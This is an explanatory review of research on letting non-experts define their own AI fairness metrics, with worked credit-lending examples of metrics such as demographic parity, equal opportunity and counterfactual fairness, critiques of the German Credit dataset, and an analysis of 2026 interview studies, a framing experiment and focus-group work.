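# Letting people define their own AI fairness metrics: asking, clarifying, recording and measuring

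## What a fairness metric is and why people are asked to write their own

A fairness metric measures how far an automated system departs from some idea of fair treatment. It may use the system's decisions, the records of the people concerned, or the inner workings of the model. Machine learning specialists have written dozens of these metrics, and they usually choose which one to apply. Some researchers now ask people whom the decisions could affect to say in their own words what would make a system fair, then help them turn the answer into something a computer can check. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from two studies of credit rating published in 2026.

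Such a model takes what a bank knows about an applicant, such as age, savings and past loans, and labels the applicant a good or a bad risk. Each item of information is a feature. For people who borrowed in the past, the bank also has a record of whether they kept to the contract, and researchers treat that record as the correct answer, or ground-truth label. Set the model's label against the record and every borrower falls into one of four boxes: a right approval, a wrong approval, a right refusal or a wrong refusal. (Textbooks call these true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.) Suppose a model has judged 300 past borrowers, and the group to protect is people under 25:

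| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Good record, model approves | 48 | 120 |
| Good record, model refuses | 12 | 30 |
| Bad record, model approves | 8 | 10 |
| Bad record, model refuses | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

### Metrics for groups

Both credit studies offered participants the same eight metrics, six for groups and two for individuals. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, print a formula for each. In the formulas Ŷ = 1 means that the model labels a person good, Y = 1 means that the person's record is good, and G is the group, so that P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G) is the share of a group that the model approves. A group metric is the share for the protected group minus the share for everybody else, and the ideal is zero. For the invented borrowers above, five of the six come out like this:

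| Metric | Share to compare | Under 25 | 25 and over | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G) | 56% | 65% | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Predictive equality | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Equalized odds | the larger of the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps | – | – | 0 |
| Outcome test | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G) | 85.7% | 92.3% | 6.6 |

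Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups, regardless of who paid. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people with good records, and predictive equality compares them only among people with bad records, for whom every approval is a mistake. Equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality to hold. The outcome test compares the share of people approved by the model who had good records.

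This model is perfect by equalized odds but 9 points off by demographic parity. Both figures are correct, and no tuning could bring both to zero while keeping the model useful. If a model approves a share t of good payers and a share f of bad payers in both groups, then its approval rate in a group where a share b pays is t·b + f·(1 − b). The two groups' approval rates must therefore differ by (t − f) times the difference in b, which here is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.09. The gap closes only if the groups repay equally often or if t equals f, in which case the model approves bad payers as often as good ones. *Fairness definitions explained and illustrated with examples* (2025) demonstrates such conflicts on a dataset, and adds that a proper check has to cover many subgroups defined by combinations of sensitive features.

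The choice of metric also affects a lender's profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced both equal opportunity and equalized odds, analyzed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected feature. Using a single cut-off score for all races earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are old and come from one scoring system, but they show why a lender is unlikely to be indifferent between definitions.

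The sixth group metric, conditional statistical parity, compares approval rates between groups among people who share the same value of a "legitimate" feature, meaning one that ought to count, such as length of employment. The rate for each group is P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ L = l, G), where L is the legitimate feature and G is the group. The interface that Luo and colleagues built for *I think this is fair* gives counts for 200 test cases. Among people with more than four years in a job, the model approved 14 of 15 women and 74 of 81 men (93% and 91%). Among those with one to four years, it approved 16 of 20 women and 33 of 41 men (80% for both). Among people who were unemployed or had worked for less than a year, it approved 16 of 20 women and 17 of 23 men (80% and 74%).

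Add the bands together and the picture turns round. The model approved 46 of 55 women, or 84%, and 124 of 145 men, or 86%. Women do about as well as men or better within each band and slightly worse overall, because 56% of the men have long employment and only 27% of the women do. Whether that clears the model depends on whether length of employment is a fair thing to hold against someone, and the formula cannot settle that. (The groups are also tiny. One more refusal among the 15 women would move their rate by nearly 7 points.)

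### Metrics for individuals

Counterfactual fairness, in the version both credit studies used, is a simple test. Take each applicant, change one feature such as gender, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. The score is the share of people whose label stays the same:

(1/N) Σ 1{p(X, A_true) = p(X, A_changed)}

Here p is the model's label, A is the feature that changes, X is all the other features, and the expression in braces equals 1 when the two labels agree. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes the opposite measure, an "Unfairness Score", which is the fraction of people whose label would change if A changed.

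Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, meant something more demanding. Their definition needs a causal model, a map of which features influence which. From what is known about a person, one first works out the likely hidden background factors, U. Then one sets the protected feature to another value, and lets the change run forward through the map to everything that depends on it, including the decision. The decision is fair if its probabilities come out the same:

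P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a)

Under the original definition, only things that do not depend causally on A stay fixed. The paper that proposed it gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The simple test changes a driver's race and nothing else. If the insurer's model uses only the colour of the car, this does not change the price, and the model gets a perfect score. Under the original definition, changing the driver's race also changes the likely colour of the car, so the price changes and the model fails.

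So a good score on the simple test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. But an interviewer can explain the test in a sentence, and it doesn't need a causal map, which Kusner and colleagues themselves treat as a strong assumption. A participant who says "change my gender and nothing should happen" may well mean this test, while one who is thinking of all the ways being a woman has affected her savings and job history means the test that uses a causal map.

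Consistency is the remaining metric. It compares each person's label with the labels of the most similar people in the data, five of them in the credit studies:

1 − (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − average of ŷ over the five nearest neighbours of i|

An approved applicant with four approved neighbours and one refused neighbour contributes a discrepancy of |1 − 0.8| = 0.2. The score is 1 minus the average discrepancy across all applicants. The formula is easy, but identifying the "nearest" neighbours is harder, because somebody has to decide which differences between two people make them dissimilar and how much each difference counts.

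### The German Credit dataset

Both studies used the German Credit dataset, which fairness researchers have used for years. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), an early catalogue of metrics, used it as its only worked example. The dataset holds 1,000 cases, each with 20 features, including age, savings, job, number of dependents, purpose of the loan and whether the borrower had a landline telephone. According to *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, 700 cases are good, meaning that the borrower complied with the contract, 300 are bad, and the loans date from 1973 to 1975.

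The studies used these data to train a logistic regression model, a simple model that gives each feature a weight. It labelled 76% of the test cases correctly. Approving everybody would be right for 70% of the full dataset, so the model's accuracy is not impressive, but an exercise in judging fairness does not require a more accurate model.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists worse problems. The data cover only people who were granted a loan by one regional bank in the 1970s, and bad cases are oversampled. Every metric that uses the record Y (equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds and the outcome test) therefore describes only applicants the bank had already accepted. The usual edition also reverses the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of borrowers appear to be German. Anyone who uses those labels to protect "foreign workers" is therefore protecting nearly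 the whole sample. The borrowers' sex can't be recovered either, because single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced. The credit studies still took gender from that column, so the counts of "women" and "men" above are at best approximate.

This matters rather little for finding out what people consider fair, because a participant can hold a view about gender and lending regardless of what the column contains. It matters more when participants look at a computed result for women or foreign workers and adjust their view in response, because the result describes some other group.

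Records can mislead even when they are coded correctly. The same survey gives the example of COMPAS, a set of American court data used to predict reoffending. Its label is re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol. A model can satisfy equal opportunity on such labels and still treat people unequally when its predictions are compared with what they actually did.

### Thresholds, outcomes and procedures

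No real model scores a perfect zero, so someone must set a threshold, which is the largest departure from zero they will tolerate. Participants in the credit studies were told that it was the most unfairness they were willing to accept, from 0% to 100%. A fairness criterion combines a metric, the groups or features it applies to, and a threshold, so that a model can pass or fail it.

There is no agreed standard for thresholds. *I think this is fair* (Luo and colleagues) reports two common conventions: an American legal benchmark, under which the lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher, and a working rule that allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The invented model above meets both, with a ratio of 56/65, or 0.86, and a gap of 9 points. Someone who would tolerate a gap of only 5 points would call it unfair. The two conventions can also conflict. Approval rates of 30%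 and 39% are within 10 points of each other, but their ratio is 0.77, which is below the 80% benchmark.

A recorded threshold of "95%" can't be interpreted unless the record also states which way the scale runs. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of credit rating, followed the metrics' formulas, so 0% meant perfect fairness for the group metrics but 100% meant perfect fairness for the two individual ones. *I think this is fair* defines every threshold as the distance from the ideal result, so 0% always means no tolerance.

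All eight metrics concern outcome fairness, which is judged by the decisions a system produces. Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches those decisions, in practice mostly which features it uses and how much weight it gives them. The oldest procedural rule, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, is to leave out the protected features. This does not ensure fair outcomes, because the insurer in the red car example never looks at race and still treats people unfairly. Conversely, a model may use age and approve good payers at the same rate in every age group, but someone who thinks a bank should not ask about age will still object. Researchers have no standard metrics for procedural fairness. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, report that the few concrete efforts either check whether a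 model uses inappropriate features or remove them.

### Who chooses the metric

Because so many definitions conflict, the choice among them matters, and their number keeps growing. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, put the number of proposed metrics at more than fifty; *I think this is fair* cites a count of 109, of which about twenty are in wide use. Experts mostly start from the features that discrimination law protects, usually gender, age or race, and pick a metric that is popular, easy to compute or close to a legal test, rather than working through all the options. Sometimes they reuse the metric their organisation used last time. They tend to prefer group metrics, because nobody has a general way to measure how similar two people are, and they often apply one metric to every feature. Nearly half of the published work on reducing unfairness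 relies on a single metric.

None of this is unreasonable for an engineer with a deadline. But choosing between equal opportunity and demographic parity means deciding whether past repayment should count when groups are compared, and a background in statistics gives no special authority on that. This has led to three kinds of effort to involve other people.

One way is to explain the existing metrics and let people pick. *EARN Fairness* did this with 18 members of the public and the eight metrics described above. A computer can use the answer directly, but people may not understand the metrics they are choosing between. Verheyden and colleagues gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four metrics for a system that matches people to vacancies. Most participants correctly identified the group that the system disadvantaged most. But on a test of how the dashboard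 and its metrics worked, the median score was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. How well people felt they understood was related to their prior familiarity, not to their scores. Most of the marks were for questions about the dashboard's own combined score, and only 16% were for questions that asked directly for metric definitions, so the test does not cleanly measure whether people understand a metric such as demographic parity. The result is still a reason not to assume that people who choose a metric confidently understand it.

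Researchers can instead ask people to judge single decisions, or to choose between two models, and infer which metric best fits the answers. This is less work for participants, but they don't see the metric, and Luo and colleagues warn in *EARN Fairness* that the choices may match people's real views poorly.

The last is to let people state fairness in their own terms and build the calculation from that, as both 2026 credit studies did. *Empowering Affected Individuals* gives three reasons for involving the people affected: people understand fairness in different ways that hardly fit one metric, existing metrics miss nuances, and the public's ideas often differ from expert practice. The third is weaker support for open-ended definition, because a longer list of metrics would be enough if the public merely preferred different ones from the experts. In *EARN Fairness*, for instance, nobody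 ranked demographic parity first, but everybody found another metric on the list to rank first.

Only the argument from missing nuances needs the open-ended approach, because the other two methods limit people to existing metrics, which don't cover some ordinary opinions. For example, "My savings should matter more than my age" is about the weights inside the model, and none of the eight metrics can express it. The menu includes one ready-made pair, equalized odds, but no option for someone who wants, say, both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

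When people describe fairness in their own words, somebody has to translate what they say into a formula, and the formula may not match what they meant. Choosing equal opportunity from a list avoids this step because the option already has a formula, whether or not the person understands it. One proposed tool, a "fairness metric builder", had people write the mathematics themselves, but Luo and colleagues note in *Empowering Affected Individuals* that it looks difficult for anyone without training and that no one has evaluated it thoroughly. The translation therefore usually falls to a researcher, and the main worry about the open-ended approach is that the researcher will get it wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a participant says that young people should have the same chance of a loan as everyone else, and will accept a gap of 5 points. The invented model fails if the researcher reads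 this as demographic parity, where the gap is 9 points, but passes if the researcher reads it as equal opportunity, where the gap is zero.

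## Asking individuals: two studies of credit rating

The two credit studies of 2026 approach that translation differently, mainly because they showed participants the existing metrics at different points. In *I think this is fair*, which Luo and colleagues presented in April at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, participants worked from a list of metrics and could depart from it if nothing on it suited them. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, dated February, Luo and colleagues asked participants what fairness meant to them before showing any list. Although dated earlier, the February study cites the CHI study and builds on it. In both studies, a researcher met each participant individually and in person and asked them to think aloud. Participants did not learn how the model would rate them, because people tend to call a system fairer when it has favoured them.

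### The CHI study: starting from a list

Thirty people without training in AI took part, for about 110 minutes each. After the paperwork they had three tasks.

Participants first spent about 20 minutes choosing features. The researcher asked, "Which features do you consider crucial for assessing AI fairness?", and they ticked features on a screen and dragged them into order of priority. The screen also showed the test applicants with their recorded and predicted labels, a plain explanation of how the model worked, the weight it gave each feature, and a graph of how the features influence one another.

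Participants then spent 55 minutes, half the session, choosing metrics and setting thresholds. For each feature, they picked one of the eight metrics or an option called "Custom Fairness". The screen showed a plain-language explanation of each listed metric, its strengths and weaknesses, a bar chart of the model's result, and the individual applicants behind the figures. Custom Fairness was an open form with none of this information. Participants said what they wanted or wrote it by hand, while the researcher took notes and asked clarifying questions. The software could not compute these definitions, so participants did not see how the model performed on their own metrics. They then set a threshold for each pair of feature and metric.

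In the last ten minutes, the researcher pointed out that metrics can conflict and invited participants to reorder their pairs. Throughout, the researcher explained the tasks and the software but offered no opinion about fairness.

Luo and colleagues analyzed 26 of the 30 people, leaving out four whose idea of fairness did not concern outcomes. The 26 chose an average of six features each to protect. Experts who use this dataset usually protect age, gender and foreign worker status. Participants chose those three most often too, with each picked by 20 or 21 people, but 15 people also chose the telephone, 12 chose dependents and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Nobody chose the amount of credit, the only one of the 20 features left unpicked. The most common reason for choosing a feature was that it had nothing to do with repaying a loan, as when one participant said of the telephone, "I think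 that's just nonsense."

Together the 26 people made 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. The published results list them person by person, so one can count people as well as choices:

| Choice | Pairs | People | Most pairs from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 | 4 |
| Custom Fairness | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 | 3 |
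| Consistency | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 | – |

Counting people is more informative than counting pairs, because three participants each applied a single choice to eight features and so account for 24 of the 128 pairs. Counterfactual fairness has a larger lead when counting people. Of the 26 participants, 13 chose it on its own and another seven chose it only as part of a custom metric, for a total of 20. Most participants (20) used different metrics for different features.

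Nearly all of the custom metrics combine metrics from the list, such as counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity. Five of the 28 combine equal opportunity with the "true negative rate", the share of bad payers whom the model refuses. That share is 1 minus the share of bad payers whom the model approves, so the gap between two groups is the same size for either share. Equal opportunity plus an equal true negative rate is therefore equalized odds, which was already on the list. The two people who asked for this combination may not have recognized it there, or they may have meant something slightly different, which we can't check because the published results give only the researcher's shorthand and not their words.

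Participants tolerated little unfairness. For the most common pairings of metric and feature, average thresholds ranged from 3.2% (equalized odds for foreign workers) to 6% (counterfactual fairness for age), well below the 10 points that many experts allow. The exact figures deserve less weight than the general strictness. One person set 0.5% for all six of their features and another set 10% for all five, which looks more like a personal habit than a judgment about each metric. Also, in the smaller test groups, one decision can move a rate by 5 points or more, so a 3% threshold in effect allows no unfairness.

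When the researcher invited the 26 participants to reconsider, 10 changed their priorities. Nine reordered their lists, eight of them by moving a single feature, and the tenth replaced credit history with age. The participants had just heard that their metrics might conflict, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people would change their minds unprompted. The tenth participant may have been correcting a mistake rather than changing her mind. She explained that age does not matter to a loan and credit history does, which suggests she had just realized that the list was for features that should not count against people.

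Luo and colleagues judged from what participants said as they worked that all of them understood the metrics. There was no test of this, and nine participants complained that the metrics took a lot of time and effort to grasp. There is also some cause for doubt because one participant, who combined consistency with counterfactual fairness, wrongly thought that "if we do one of these things another metric will also come true". For example, a model could approve every man and refuse every woman, in data where each person's five nearest neighbours are of the same gender as that person. Everyone would get the same label as their neighbours, so consistency would be perfect, but changing anyone's gender would change their label, so the counterfactual score would be zero.

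### People whose idea of fairness did not fit

The four people left out of the analysis wanted the model's decisions to depend on whether an applicant could afford the loan. They picked features such as the amount of credit and the state of the checking account, and deliberately ignored gender. Two of them also said that everyone should go through the same procedure, which one compared to testing everybody with the same litmus paper. Luo and colleagues call this view "affordability fairness". Three more participants judged outcomes but also said that the model should never have received certain features, such as the telephone or gender. The researchers removed that part of their answers.

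The exclusions were reasonable, because someone who picks savings as a proper basis for lending and someone who picks gender in order to protect women are doing opposite things, and a count that mixed them would be meaningless. The paper also reports the exclusions openly. But the study was about how ordinary people assess fairness, and seven of its 30 participants had an idea of fairness that the session could not accommodate. Its findings about metrics and thresholds therefore cover only the people, and the parts of people's answers, that fitted the format.

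The opening question may have caused some of the trouble. Features that are "crucial for assessing AI fairness" could be the ones a fair bank should rely on, or the ones it should not hold against anyone. The four seem to have read the question the first way. A follow-up question might have kept them in the study, because their view also applies to outcomes. If people who can afford a loan should get one, then a fair model refuses few applicants who would repay, and a computer can count those refusals.

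Some participants who wanted to keep a feature out of the model may also have expressed that wish in the main results by choosing counterfactual fairness. A model that ignores a feature always passes the simple test of counterfactual fairness for that feature, and none of the other listed metrics offers this guarantee. Counterfactual fairness is therefore the closest fit for a person who thinks the telephone is irrelevant and has to choose among eight outcome metrics. Eight participants did explain their choice as a way to remove the influence of irrelevant features. This probably accounts for a good part of the metric's popularity, and it would mean that the CHI study recorded some procedural notions as outcome metrics.

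### The February study: starting from people's own words

*Empowering Affected Individuals*, by Luo and colleagues, included procedural notions of fairness. Eighteen people took part, for about 95 minutes each. The researcher first introduced sample applicants and a sheet describing the 20 features, and explained how the model had learned, how much weight it gave each feature, and which features the law protects. The researcher then asked the open question "What does fairness mean to you" and invited participants to say how they would check whether the AI was fair.

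Only after hearing the answer did the researcher bring out cards explaining the same eight metrics. The researcher presented them as examples that might help participants put numbers on their notions, and said that they were not meant to change those notions. Participants then built their criteria in a prototype with four parts:

1. Apply a listed metric to any feature, with groups and a threshold of the participant's choosing.
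2. Join several listed metrics with AND or OR, put them in order of priority, or give them weights.
3. Build a new outcome metric by choosing a probability and the conditions under which to calculate it.
4. Set rules for the model's use of features, for example that age must have no weight.

When the prototype could not express an idea, the participant described or sketched it, the researcher helped define it precisely, and the participant checked the result. The researchers then wrote the code during the session, so every participant could see how the model performed on their own criteria.

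Participants mostly formed their ideas of fairness by considering the features. Thirteen of the 18 imagined how the system might treat somebody else. Five drew on their own disadvantages; "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason," one said. Thirteen also defined for themselves which groups to protect. One participant protected both people under 25 and people over 65, whereas the usual practice with these data is to protect only the young.

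The 18 people produced 47 criteria:

| Type | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed metric as it stands | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Listed metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, both for gender |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | A limit on the share of good payers the model refuses |
| New procedural metric | 18 | 12 | No use of gender, telephone or foreign worker status |

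Even the people who used the listed metrics unchanged seldom used them as experts do. Only two of the 15 criteria these people gave concerned a legally protected feature.

The new outcome metrics were of two sorts. Three narrowed a comparison between groups by adding conditions. One participant, for instance, wanted foreign workers and others to have the same chance of approval among people with bad records and short loans (up to one year according to the text, up to two according to the formula). This is predictive equality with an extra condition. The other three used the false negative rate, the share of all good payers whom the model refuses:

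false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

For the 300 invented borrowers in the table at the start, the model refuses 42 of 210 good payers, or 20%. The rate is the same in each age group, so the model satisfies equal opportunity. But someone who would accept a rate of at most 10% would call the model unfair, because too many people who deserve a loan are refused one, whatever their age. The excluded participants in the CHI study had a similar concern.

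Ten of the 18 procedural criteria prohibited the model from using certain features at all. The other eight were more elaborate. One required the model to give some weight to credit history and savings, put credit history above every other feature, and give no weight to gender and age, although both were allowed in the data.

Luo and colleagues count 32 of the 47 criteria as self-defined and conclude that people strongly preferred to define their own. That count is generous, because the eight combinations consist of listed metrics, the false negative rate is a standard metric, and leaving features out is a long-established rule. Without these, about 11 criteria remain that an expert could not have found ready-made. But the 24 new outcome and procedural criteria are more useful for deciding whether to ask open-ended questions, because a session that offered only the eight listed metrics would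 have missed all of them.

The work was demanding. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 0 to 21, mental demand averaged 11.9 and effort 10.6, and one participant rated them 20 and 21. The paper describes the overall average of 7.0 as low, but that average includes physical demand (2.7), which is naturally low for someone sitting at a screen.

Participants nevertheless seem to have understood what they were doing. They averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. They took the test only at the end, when the explanations were fresh, so it can't show how much they learned or how long they remembered it. It also covered general concepts, not whether each person's formula matched what they meant. Still, the score is far above the 43% that Verheyden and colleagues' participants averaged after using a dashboard. The two tests had different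 questions, but people probably learn more from an hour and a half with a patient researcher than from a dashboard.

### Do the combinations come from people's values or from the list?

In the CHI study, almost every choice was a listed metric or a combination of listed metrics. In the February study, where people had spoken first, this was still true of 23 of the 29 outcome criteria. Luo and colleagues report that the metric cards helped people in the pilot sessions without influencing their criteria, but they give no data for this.

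Some remarks suggest that the list of options may have influenced participants' choices. The CHI participant who made eight of the 28 custom choices combined consistency, counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity for every feature. She told the researchers that the different types were hard to remember and that she felt both individual and group fairness, the two headings in the software, should count. In the February study, a participant first said that for two identical people "there shouldn't be any prediction difference" because of gender, which is almost exactly the simple counterfactual test. Her final criterion also required demographic parity. She explained that a fair model should "satisfy all of them", apparently referring to the cards.

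But the same participant had also worried about a historical bias against women, and someone with that worry might well want equal approval rates. The card may only have helped her express a view she already held. Some participants struggled to say what fairness meant to them at all, and a few examples may have helped them give a clear answer instead of a vague one.

Another, more mundane explanation is that asking for more fairness was always the safe answer, because participants never had to accept a less accurate model or give up one metric to get another. The prototype let them join metrics with OR, weights or an order of priority, but all eight combinations used AND, which made each added metric one more requirement.

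One experiment, in another setting, has tested whether the way researchers present a choice of metrics changes the outcome. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) gave 109 people in Zurich, all with a background in science or engineering, a story about an employment agency that uses predictions to allocate places in a job coaching program. Everyone saw how often the predictions were right and wrong for Black and for white job seekers. A random half then read short descriptions of four metrics with neutral labels and picked one. The other half instead answered which outcomes benefit a job seeker (three options) and whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find work after coaching (two options). Each pair of answers led to one of the same four metrics.

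The totals in the paper yield these counts:

| Metric | Picked directly (54 people) | Reached through the questions (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy in both groups | 19 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 |
| Equal share who get a place and then a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that people's views of fairness are malleable, and they regard their own guidance as beneficial because it makes people consider who gains. They put most weight on the rise from 4 to 10 in the last row, which they report as statistically significant, though on these counts a standard test falls short of the usual 5% level. The change in equal opportunity is bigger and has a mechanical explanation. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to that metric, so people answering at random would reach it half the time, and 31 of 55 is not far from half. The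 result would look much the same whether or not the guided group thought harder about fairness. The layout of the questions alone could therefore move many people from one metric to another, which is uncomfortable for anyone who runs these sessions.

Nobody in the CHI study chose demographic parity, but 14 of the 54 people who picked directly in the Zurich experiment did. Coaching may help anyone who gets it, while a loan can harm a person who can't repay, so it makes sense that people care more about past repayment when the subject is credit. Even for credit, though, demographic parity is part of three of the eight combined criteria in the February study. And a CHI participant who chose equalized odds for foreign workers explained that applicants, "regardless good credit or bad credit, should have the same chance", which fits demographic parity at least as well.

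The most direct evidence on this question would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to state their criteria before or after seeing the list, with everything else the same and with coders who don't know which group a transcript comes from. Researchers could also remove the card for counterfactual fairness from the list. If people who have never seen the card keep describing the idea in their own words, the idea is theirs. The list had much of the influence if combinations that include counterfactual fairness disappear along with the card. Researchers could also ask people to choose between a model that meets both halves of their combination and a more accurate one that meets only one half.

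Some of this evidence may already exist. The February recordings contain what each person said before seeing the cards, and comparing those statements with the finished criteria would show what people added afterwards. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but it does offer a hint. Nine people asked to exclude a feature, although the prototype had no way to do this and no card mentioned it. The ten criteria that came from these requests are the best evidence in either study of a view that people brought with them.

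### Order, explanation and the model's workings

The February order is better for finding out what people think. It takes a few minutes and gives researchers a statement against which to check everything that follows. Putting the list first suits a narrower purpose, such as finding out which of several available metrics a group would accept. But the February participants had already seen the features, the weights and the legal categories, so it's not surprising that they then talked about features. A researcher who wants to know whether people think of fairness in other terms, such as the right to an explanation or a second opinion, would have to ask before showing them any of this material.

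People can't choose sensibly among metrics they don't understand, so a study that gives them a list has to explain the metrics. But an explanation can also sway their choice. In the CHI study, the screen for conditional statistical parity presented the case for the metric in the words of someone who believes that "this definition best aligns with my ideal definition of fairness". It recommended comparing people by traits such as their job and savings instead of by whether their credit is good or bad. Two participants later defended the metric, saying that grouping people by real features is more objective than grouping them by the recorded label. They may have thought so anyway, but a neutral description would have left less doubt about whether the screen influenced them.

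A researcher can check that participants understand a metric without arguing for or against it. Kandul and colleagues required participants to calculate their chosen metric correctly for both groups before continuing. The same exercise would work for a metric that a participant has invented, and it might show the participant and the researcher early on that the formula is not what the participant had in mind.

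Showing people how the model works lets them express opinions they otherwise couldn't. For example, they need to know that the model has weights before they can ask for savings to outweigh credit history. These weights are easy to show in logistic regression. In a more complex model, researchers must estimate each feature's influence with a separate explanation method, so a criterion such as "gender must have no weight" depends on how good the estimate is.

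People risk treating the model and its data as the standard for what is reasonable. One CHI participant saw on a chart that most applicants had one dependent and few had two, and used this to argue that the number of dependents should not count against anyone. The researchers had warned participants that such displays might reflect biases in the data. CHI participants could also see the model's score on a metric while they decided how much unfairness to accept on it, which makes it tempting to set a threshold the model already meets. Asking for the threshold before showing the score would avoid that.

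### How far the results carry

With 26 and 18 participants, the percentages are rough. Even if the 26 were a random sample of the public, a count of zero for demographic parity would be compatible with about one in nine people choosing it. But they were not a random sample, and both studies recruited partly through a university. In the CHI study, 29 of the 30 people had a degree, as did 14 of the 18 in the February study. Most were young. All were potential borrowers judging an old dataset, with no loan of their own at stake.

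Credit is also unusual in that banks have an obvious interest in repayment, most people accept that interest, and the data include a record that seems to show who deserved a loan. In hiring or medical care there may be no such record, and people might ask for very different things.

Finally, the evidence comes from one research group. Luo, Nakao, Chollet and Stumpf co-wrote both studies and *EARN Fairness*, and all three studies used the German Credit data and the same eight metrics. These shared materials may partly explain why the studies agree on some findings, such as people's low support for demographic parity in lending. No other team has yet repeated either study with its own list of metrics and explanations.

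## Asking groups: focus groups, workshops and negotiation

A bank can measure its model against the 47 criteria from the February study, but it has only one model to adjust, so somebody must decide which criteria count when they conflict. After interviews, the researcher or the bank makes that decision. In a group session, participants can at least hear each other's reasons, and sometimes they make the decision themselves. Researchers have held such sessions with people who post on social media or use dating apps, with the staff of a microlender, and with potential borrowers.

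### Do groups produce more ideas?

Only weak evidence supports the common argument for groups, that one person's remark prompts another's. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a post on a research nonprofit's blog, describes a 2017 experiment by Guest and colleagues. They randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to 40 focus groups or 40 individual interviews, and asked about common health problems in their community. The groups named 32 different problems and the interviewees 31, although the groups contained 310 men and the interviews only 40. Men mentioned mental illness 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. The post counts this in favour of groups, although the groups produced far fewer mentions per man.

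*Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* reports a similar pattern. Focus groups produced 30 items and interviews produced 29, but the interviews produced about twice as many per person, and neither method produced all the items.

Groups save researchers time. *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* (Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues, 2024) compared focus groups with interviews, asking patients, medical staff and policy experts about a new treatment for bleeding in the brain. Focus groups with 18 people produced 34 themes and took the researchers 95 hours, while interviews with 17 people produced 58 themes and took 315 hours. The groups yielded about twice as many themes per hour of work. But people in the groups tended to stress agreement and support, which is a drawback for anyone trying to find out where they differ.

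All three comparisons come from health research, so they are only a rough guide to sessions about fairness. They suggest that interviewing people separately gives the fullest account of each person's views. Luo and colleagues piloted a group workshop for *Empowering Affected Individuals*, but ran the study itself with individuals. The reason to use a group would have to be what people do with each other's ideas.

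### Creators and dating app users

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to have groups write metrics. They held four 90-minute online focus groups with 13 people in total. Six posted art, animation, dance or history on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven used dating apps. All depended on a recommender system, the software that determines whose posts or profiles other people see.

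Each group did four activities, and in each one people wrote down their own ideas in a shared document before discussing them:

1. They described their experience of the platforms and how they thought the algorithms worked.
2. They recalled times when a platform had treated them fairly or unfairly. The researchers gave no definition of fairness, and compiled a list of concerns from the discussion.
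3. They picked one platform that everybody knew, listed fairness goals for it, and condensed the goals into a short definition.
4. They each invented at least one metric for one of their goals.

For every metric, participants had to answer four questions. What data would it need? Which groups of users would it compare? How would they know that the platform had become fair? How would they know that it was still not fair enough? The last two questions ask for a threshold in ordinary language, and they make people think about what failure would look like. Some of the answers were:

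| Participant | What the metric measures | Sign of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Average exposure of creators from different demographic groups | Fair if the groups are within 5% of each other |
| History educator | Exposure of good content, compared by race, language, gender and so on | Unfair if small creators of good content still get very few views |
| Dating app user | Share of the people a user wants to reach who see the user's profile | Fair at 50–60% or more |
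| Dating app user | Diversity of the profiles a user sees, within stated preferences | Fair if every user's recommendations score at least 50% |
| Dating app user | How much of its sorting and matching the app explains | Fair if the app shows every mechanism |

The dancer's metric is close to demographic parity, with views in place of approvals. A platform could compute it if it knew its creators' demographics and settled what "within 5%" means. The next section covers this kind of ambiguity. The history educator's metric is much harder to compute because it needs a measure of quality, which Smith and colleagues describe as an open problem. Measuring quality by likes would be circular, since a post that the algorithm hides can't collect many.

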